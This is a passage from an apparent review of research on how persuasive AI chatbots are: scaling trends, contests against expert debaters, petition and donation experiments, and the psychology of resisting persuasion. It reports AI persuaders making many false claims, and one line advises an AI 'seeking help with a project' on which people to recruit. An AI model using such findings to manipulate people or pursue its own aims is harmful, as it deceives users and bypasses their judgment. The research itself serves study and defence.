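Across all the experiments, instructing the AI to give facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Techniques that human campaigners favor, such as listening first or appealing to the other person's values, were less effective than using no technique. They may work better for humans, since people may not believe that a chatbot cares about them.

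Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in effects, and 75% among commercial models. It can't be the only factor, since the instruction to show that other people agree produced 12 claims per conversation and still did worse than the basic instruction, which produced four. An instruction to give facts also changes other things about a conversation, so the claims themselves may not account for all of the 0.3 points.

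The reward model's choices are consistent with this. It had no explicit instruction to prefer facts, but when it chose the open models' replies, the number of claims per conversation rose by 1.15. The search found ordinary arguments with more evidence in them, and no trick phrase or hidden weakness. It was unlikely to find either, because it could only choose among a dozen sensible chatbot replies, which would almost never include a bizarre message even if one would work far better.

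### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Many of the extra claims were false. The researchers had an AI model with web search rate all 466,769 claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the instruction was to give facts and 78% under the other instructions. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points.

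The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict larger effects once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They lean towards seeing the errors as a by-product, which would make sense if a model that has to produce 20 claims in nine minutes runs short of true ones. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence about how persuasive a determined and skilful liar could be.

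According to the paper's summary, the methods that raised persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This is true of instructing models to give facts and of using the reward model, but not of increasing model size. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A persuader with enough true facts may therefore not have to give up any accuracy, though it could still mislead by leaving things out.

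### Tailoring the message to the person

If each person could be won over by a message specific to them, a persuader that knew more about its target should do much better. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader and untailored messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

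The *Science* study was large enough to detect a small effect. Its results on interaction differ from those of Argyle and colleagues, but it found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried three methods: putting the person's opinion and reasons in the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, politics and trust in AI. Each method added less than one point on average.

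Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which different people respond to the same message in much the same way. If so, the best letter for Anna is close to the best letter for everybody, and learning more about her helps little. But the result would look the same if people differed a lot and the models couldn't work out how. The digital twins in the last section gained little from 500 answers per person, so it would be surprising if these persuaders had gained much from a dozen facts. The experiment also provides little evidence about secrets like the feud between Anna's father and the contractor, which nobody would learn from her age and party.

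### Everything at once, and results from 2026

To estimate what a persuader could do with every advantage, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of AI model, training, instructions and personal data. The average effect in these was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, it was about 26 points. The persuaders in these 500 conversations made 22.5 claims per conversation on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

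At 15.9 points, this is well above the earlier study's ceiling of 12 points. The two studies used different countries and issues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the earlier ceiling was for one short message from a model not trained to persuade, and changing those conditions was enough to exceed it. Further changes in conditions could also push the effect above 15.9 points.

There is little newer evidence. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a model on persuasive examples raised attitude change by 73%, whereas imitation training had added almost nothing in the *Science* study. The baseline was a model trained only on conspiracy material, which may be easy to improve on. The benefit of training also depended on participants' prior views, and opinions were hardest to shift on subjects they knew from daily life, such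 as the effects of social media. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it compares them with human experts and does not measure how persuasiveness changes with compute. The best measurements of returns to scale therefore still come from models from early 2025 or before.

### Extending the line

It is tempting to continue the measured trend. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of a leading model at 10.6 points and predict gains of 1.59 points from ten times the compute and 3.19 from a hundred times. After *k* tenfold increases, the trend gives an effect of

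10.6 + 1.59*k*,

which is 20.1 points for a million times the compute (*k* = 6).

The trend can't continue forever, because nobody can agree more than 100%. In the third experiment, people who had talked to a persuader ended at about 72 on average, which puts the control group at about 61. The largest possible average effect was therefore 39 points, which would put everyone at 100. The straight line reaches that limit after 18 tenfold increases. The last column of the table uses a more realistic curve that flattens as it rises. It assumes that each tenfold increase raises the log-odds of the average score by a constant amount, chosen to match the first gain of 1.59 points.

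| Training compute, relative to a leading model of 2025 | Commercial models' trend (0.32 per tenfold) | All models' trend (1.59 per tenfold) | Curve that flattens towards 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 100 times | 11.2 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| 10⁶ times | 12.5 | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| 10¹² times | 14.4 | 29.7 | 25.8 |
| 10¹⁸ times | 16.4 | 39.2 | 30.4 |

At a million times the compute, the estimated effect depends far more on the choice of trend than on the top of the scale, which hardly matters yet. The commercial models are nearest to this range, but their trend is so uncertain that the effect could be anywhere from 3.5 to 21.7 points. All the measurements together span less than five tenfold increases in compute, so the lower rows of the table go far beyond anything tested.

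Predictions about larger models can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. The published version of *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) fits several curves to the same data. The logarithmic curve implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by 5.8 points. An S-shaped curve that fits slightly better puts the difference at 1.25 points. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the range tested.

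The extrapolation could also be too low. It assumes that a larger model does the same thing a little better, so it would miss a new ability, such as working out what is special about a particular listener. It also counts only training compute, and a persuader might use far more to think about each reply. A score of 100 on a policy question also doesn't mean that a persuader controls anyone, because a person who completely agrees that the government should build more houses may still do nothing about it.

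Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI persuasion to keep improving in the near future, mainly through training and instructions that get models to use more information. They also give reasons why the improvement might be limited. Further scaling needs enormous amounts of compute, and it is unclear how long investment can supply it. According to influential theories of communication, there are also hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, though these experiments did not test for such limits and show no clear sign of having reached one.

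The third reason, which they think may be the most important, is attention. Long conversations full of facts were the most persuasive, but people outside a study may not want to have them. Participants continued for seven turns on average when two were enough to get paid, so they can't have found it too tedious, but they had all signed up to take a survey.

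## Experiments that set AI against skilled human persuaders

A shift of 10 points after a short conversation is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled human would have moved the same people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 receivers had 18,978 conversations, some with AI models and some with people who had strong incentives to persuade them.

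### The contest

Three of the experiments used the same task. A receiver rated her agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then paired her at random with a human or an AI model for a text conversation, and nobody told her which. She could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. Afterwards she rated her agreement again.

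Some receivers instead chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. This group, called an active control, let researchers account for any changes in people's answers caused by answering the same question twice or by having a pleasant chat.

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. The table shows the people they were compared with. Effects are in percentage points relative to the control group.

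| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
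| Coached elite debaters | 43 | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople had finished at the top of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation that grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

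The AI models moved receivers by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Among receivers who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some of those who switched will have started just below the middle of the scale and needed to move only a few points to cross it.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. They went on to write longer messages with about half as many checkable claims again, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. When the researchers compared the debaters each time with the AI in the same experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a slightly different statistical model.)

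An average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. Nobody's estimate exceeded the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 4 points lower. But each random layperson had only about eight conversations and each coached debater about 25, so the statistical model pulled every estimate towards the average for that person's group, which could hide an exceptional individual. Without that adjustment, three estimates out of 318 were significantly higher than the AI's. If every human had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16, so these three are not evidence that anyone was more persuasive than the AI.

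AI is already superhuman at persuading strangers about policy in short text conversations, in the sense that it clearly beats the best humans anyone has tested. The researchers concede that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the debaters did.

### Slowing the AI down

A debater's average reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds to write. The AI's average reply was 294 words long and took less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write like debaters. A timer held back each reply for about 92 seconds. Controlling the length was harder, because the models obeyed word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the length they asked for every day. If the debaters' average is *E*, the model's average so far is *M*, and the researchers have collected a share *p* of the conversations they need,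 the next request is

(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

For example, if a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations and the target is a final average of 54, the request is (54 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words. The actual final average was 55.

At this pace, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI in the same experiment was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one.

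The AI's lead seems to have come from giving people more information per minute rather than from deeper insight into them. With deeper insight, it should have kept some of its lead at the slower pace, because a persuader that had worked out which argument would move a particular person could have made it in 50 words. The slowed AI apparently found no such arguments that the debaters missed.

Other results support this. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Receivers' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number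 of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and receivers who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied.

The test changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects, and a receiver who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. The slowed AI still had the instruction to give many facts, which suits long messages, so an AI trained to make the most of 50 words might have beaten the debaters. A draw with coached champions is still a strong result, because the champions' effect was twice that of random laypeople.

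Nobody knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that suits her. If so, the AI is running a crude search by trying arguments on the receiver, and it doesn't need to know in advance which one will work on Anna if it can try 37 of them before she leaves.

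This advantage can't grow much further, because Anna can't read any faster. At a typical 240 words a minute, six replies of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read, just over half of a 14-minute conversation. To do much better in the same time, a persuader would need to choose better claims, and these experiments offer little evidence that AI is better at that than good debaters.

### Why earlier comparisons found a draw

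Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the upper end of the interval is about 2.3 points.

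This doesn't conflict with the later results. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the AI was mostly compared with ordinary people or existing texts, so older models alone may not explain the draw. The format probably mattered too. In seven comparisons, people read a single message of less than 500 words, so the AI couldn't reply to each objection with many facts.

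The 12 results also varied much more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the AI model, format and subject together, AI did about half a standard deviation better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. That fits the speed test, but they warn that analysing so many factors with only 12 results can produce false patterns.

### Donations and signatures

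Persuading people to give something up is a better test than persuading them to change a number on a screen. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each receiver a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

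Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. (Clark gives the difference as 10.8 pence, from the first version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised.) The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

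The canvassers had to type, though, while professional fundraisers usually talk to people face to face. Nobody slowed the AI down in this experiment, so it is also unclear whether speed explains its lead.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The study did not include human persuaders, but the researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that the AI models' effects matched or exceeded many of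 those from in-person canvassing and direct messages.

Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions about the petition, but they were the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures:

| What the AI did | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Combined all the strategies | +23.7 points |
| Helped the person plan when and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Built up from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 points |
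| Gave facts about the issue | +16.2 points |

The conversations that changed opinions most were generally not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across the eight strategies. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The study therefore shows that opinion change is an unreliable guide to behaviour, but not that the two are unrelated.

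The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. The AI therefore mainly got people to act on views they already held, which is useful to a campaign but very different from getting them to act against their wishes. An AI seeking help with a project would do well to start with people who already support it.

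### Conspiracy theories and elections

Policy opinions are often loosely held, so it matters whether AI can also change beliefs that people care about. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

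In 2026 *Science* published a warning about this paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, and the fall of about 20% remained. Other work also supports the result. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced it twice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials.

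The arguments seem to matter more than whether they come from an AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced those beliefs when participants thought the AI was human. These trials didn't include a patient, well-informed human persuader, so they don't show whether one could do the same. The AI was also arguing for a position that the facts supported. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in the original study as true.

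Elections are a harder case, because voters have usually heard from both sides already. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 US election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

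Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the effect also exceeded 10 points in a related experiment about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump, which may explain the difference. If so, a persuader whose main strength is supplying information will do best on subjects people know little about.

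### How fast the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the receivers from their contests with human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals again. Most had talked to their persuader about ten months earlier, and the rest at least five months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
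| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. About a seventh of its effect remained, while the humans' effect was too small to detect. The researchers also gave receivers from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the receivers gave.

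Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect was left after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by two thirds every month, only one part in 59,000 would have been left after ten months. The comparison between experiments is rough because the topics and participants differed, but a small part of the effect apparently lasts a long time.

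The fading matters less when the persuader needs only a single action, such as a signature or a donation, or can choose the timing, as a campaign does when it talks to voters in the last week before an election. A persuader that needs someone's cooperation for a year would have to persuade them repeatedly. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Strangers, small stakes and no opponent

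All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that the AI may not outperform someone the receiver already trusts. The debaters also couldn't benefit from their reputations, because the receivers didn't know they were talking to world champions.

Receivers also had little reason to check what the AI told them, because the most they could lose was £1 or some space in their inboxes. They would want to be much surer before risking their savings, and that higher threshold lowers the Bayesian limit on persuasion. No comparable experiment has tested high-stakes decisions, and one would be hard to run ethically.

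The receivers were also paid volunteers. In the election experiments, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and stayed to listen. People who would never agree to such a conversation may be harder to persuade and are certainly harder to reach. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when it could.

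Finally, receivers heard one side for 14 minutes and then answered, whereas jurors and voters hear the other side too. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects rival persuasion to undo some of the effect, and expects whatever led people to their original views to influence them again. If both sides had equally good AI, much of its advantage over human persuaders might cancel out. An opponent might also weaken an AI persuader without answering any of its 37 claims, by convincing people that it is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, it persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased.

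## Psychological experiments on how people resist persuasion

People who discount ChatGPT's arguments because they think it is politically biased are treating it as they would a human with an interest in the outcome. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them, and that these make it safe to listen. Someone who believed everything would be so easy to exploit that she would do better to ignore everyone. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

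### Judging the source and the content

A reliable source must know the truth and want to share it. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind. Adults form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness almost at once. In a study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, ratings by people who saw a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings by people who had no time limit.

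People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. Anna therefore loses little protection by reading text instead of talking face to face. Knowing what the source wants and how often it has been right protects her better, but both are hard to find out about an anonymous account.

People also check whether a message fits with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either what Lucy says or that Gil is a doctor, and you will probably reject whichever you are less sure of. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people compare a message only with the few beliefs that come to mind as they work out what the speaker means, since checking everything they know would take too long. A persuader who reminds someone of a belief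 that supports the message can therefore make it acceptable.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that people believe first and check afterwards. His team showed participants invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and signalled after each one whether it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and that the effect disappeared in a similar experiment where knowing a statement was false told participants something useful. But in a 1993 experiment by Gilbert's team, participants read crime reports containing statements marked as false, and then chose prison sentences. Distracted participants chose sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they made it look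 milder. People seem to need spare attention to reject a claim, at least when they have no earlier beliefs to compare it with.

### How hard people are to fool

In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that people are much less gullible than most psychologists think, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described experiments in which people guess the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's guess. People should move halfway towards the guess of someone who knows as much as they do, but on average they move only a third of the way. Mercier thinks that when people make mistakes about trust, they mostly trust too little.

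Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments may be weaker evidence against this resistance than they first appear. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants obeyed a scientist's instructions to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. According to 80,000 Hours, only about a quarter of the participants who had no doubts about the setup went up to the highest voltage, and the scientist had to argue with them about the value of the research. That is still a remarkable success rate for a stranger who had only an hour to persuade them.

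Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, argues that people mostly hold strange but popular beliefs "reflectively", meaning they sincerely agree with them but rarely act on them. For example, people who say that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks say so loudly and in public, as if the CIA posed no danger to them, whereas someone who had seen her employer shredding evidence of a crime would be afraid to talk. Mercier concludes that accepting such beliefs is a much smaller failure of vigilance than it seems. This gap between agreeing and acting would also help to explain why, in the petition experiments, the conversations that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

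But the distinction makes Mercier's thesis hard to refute. If a false belief does no harm, he can call it reflective, and if people ruin themselves over it, he can say they were already inclined that way. He told the interviewer that day traders, most of whom lose money, are drawn to gambling and need no persuading. When the interviewer raised multilevel marketing, in which recruits buy stock to sell to their friends and nearly all lose money, Mercier said he didn't know how much harm it did. A persuader can profit from an existing inclination without overcoming anyone's vigilance. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* makes a similar point about small social cues, which people can usually follow without harm but which manipulators can exploit.

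The effect of repetition on belief is more direct evidence against Mercier. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition makes false claims seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Participants rated the claim that a sari is a Scottish skirt as more likely to be true if they had seen it before. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Ease is a reasonable cue when different people independently repeat what they know, but a machine can easily repeat anything. The effect is small, however, and nobody has shown that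 repetition alone can persuade people to make a significant sacrifice.

Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. Vigilance therefore fails often enough to support an industry, but it may still usually work, because fraudsters approach enormous numbers of people. Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in 2012 that some fraudsters use absurd stories on purpose, so that sceptical people drop out before the fraudster puts work into corresponding with them. If AI does the corresponding, fraudsters can use more plausible stories and pursue people who have doubts.

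How vigilant people are may also depend on who is around them. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group that shuts out dissenters and whose members seem to have abandoned their usual caution. A persuader might therefore do better by changing whom a person listens to than by arguing with them.

### Updating in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019), a draft of a book published in 2022, finds that people of all kinds respond to information by moving in the same direction, and by about the same amount. It argues that evidence for a policy rarely persuades supporters while leaving opponents unmoved or driving them further away, as would happen if people rejected whatever conflicts with their beliefs. The typical effect of an article or an advertisement is about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

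In one of his experiments, some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, Republicans supported the tax more than Democrats did, by over a point on a seven-point scale in a sample of about 1,000 people from an online labour market, and by about 2.5 points in a sample of policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. The article raised support in both parties and both samples by between half a point and a full point, or 8 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

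Coppock (2016) looked for backlash in 20 experiments and found that no demographic or prior-opinion group moved away from the information. The effects aren't exactly equal across groups, and a large enough experiment can distinguish a 3-point effect on Democrats from a 5-point effect on Republicans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI models' lead over human persuaders was similarly widespread and statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups.

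These are averages, though, and they can hide large differences between individuals. In Moore and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-5 barely changed some volunteers' views but changed others' a lot. Coppock's results show that party, age and education poorly predict who is persuadable, not that everyone is equally persuadable.

### Why small shifts say little about core commitments

Coppock describes updating as taking a weighted average of old beliefs and new information. Suppose Anna's opinion of a policy is the average of the nine arguments she has heard, and stands at 40 out of 100. A tenth argument that by itself supports a score of 90 moves her to 45. If she had already heard 99 arguments, also averaging 40, the same one would move her to 40.5. A 5-point shift in people's opinions of a tax proposal they have barely thought about is therefore weak evidence of what it would take to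 change their religion or their loyalty to their family.

The changes in opinion are also narrow. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that five opinion pieces shifted views on their own subjects for at least a month but had almost no effect on views about other issues. A piece could therefore persuade a reader to support a flat tax without making them a libertarian.

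Core commitments often involve group loyalty, which Coppock deliberately sets aside. He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. Her support for other border security measures rises from 20 to 25, because some of his arguments were informative. Her support for the wall falls from 2 to 1, because she now associates it even more with people she dislikes, and her liking for her uncle drops from 90 to 8. Real opinions about abortion have also diverged since the 1970s and 1980s, when Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same average answers. Some of this divergence may come from people changing parties to match their views.

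Strong enough arguments might still overturn a deep commitment, but even a proof can fail to do so quickly. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. David Hilbert, who had been searching for simple logical foundations, still denied in 1934 that Gödel had made his programme impossible. The proof is Mercier's favourite example of a strong argument changing minds, and he says that Bertrand Russell, Hilbert and others gave up that search as soon as they read it, which is wrong about Hilbert. If a proof couldn't quickly convince one of the best mathematicians alive that his project had failed, ordinary arguments are unlikely to quickly change most people's deepest beliefs.

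### Resistance that grows with the attempt

Some kinds of resistance get stronger when the persuader pushes harder. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named one of them reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened. In a 1976 experiment, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs in university bathrooms, and people wrote more graffiti on signs that forbade it "under any circumstances" than on signs that said "please". Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments likewise tended to refuse when the scientist gave them a direct order.

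A skilful persuader can avoid reactance by not giving orders. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported in 2000 that 10% of strangers in France gave money for the bus when asked directly, and 47.5% did when the person asking added that they were free to refuse. The size of this gap is suspect, since a journal has retracted other work by Guéguen. But Christopher Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 experiments also found that the technique works, with a smaller average effect.

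Forewarning reduces persuasion but does not prevent it. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high school students that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Students who learned this ten minutes ahead were less persuaded than those who learned it just before the talk, probably because they had used the time to think of objections. In the chatbot election experiments, the AI still persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

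Inoculation gives people a weak version of an argument along with its refutation. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 on beliefs that people rarely dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They measured agreement on a 15-point scale.

| What participants read | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack on the belief | 12.6 |
| An attack | 6.6 |
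| Arguments for the belief, then an attack | 7.4 |
| Weak objections with refutations, then an attack | 10.3 |

In the experiment in the second row, a single essay cut agreement with a near-universal belief almost in half, apparently because participants had never had to defend it. Beliefs that people have argued about may resist persuasion better than common-sense beliefs that everyone takes for granted.

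Researchers now use inoculation against misinformation, with mixed results. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques such as false dilemmas. The videos improved users' ability to recognise the techniques by about 5% on average. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that the games mostly made players more inclined to call any headline false, without making them better at telling true from false. This scepticism gives some protection against a liar but also makes it harder for an honest source to help.

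### Telling people that a machine wrote the message

Some policymakers want labels on AI-written text, partly in the hope that readers will think more critically about it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, whatever the reader's age, party or experience with AI.

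This makes sense if people are judging competence and motive. The label described the AI as an expert and didn't suggest any motive, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias gave them a reason. A label that named who had paid for the message and what they stood to gain might therefore work better than one that named the technology. It would also be harder to enforce, because people with something to hide would be the most likely to omit it.

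### Hypnosis as a test of the strongest claims

If words could make people act against their will, we might expect to see it in hypnosis, which does have surprising effects. People asked to name the colour of a word's ink are normally slower when the word names a different colour, because they can't help reading it. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible participants under hypnosis that the words in this task would later look like meaningless symbols, and the delay disappeared. Hypnotic suggestion can also relieve pain.

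These effects depend heavily on the person receiving the suggestion. Only about one person in ten is highly suggestible, and the trait is stable. When researchers retested former Stanford students after 25 years, their scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the original ones. The hypnotist's skill seems to matter much less. Theodore Barber and David Calverley found in 1964 that tape-recorded suggestions worked about as well as ones spoken in person, and many suggestions work nearly as well without any hypnosis. A superhuman hypnotist may therefore have little room to improve on these results.

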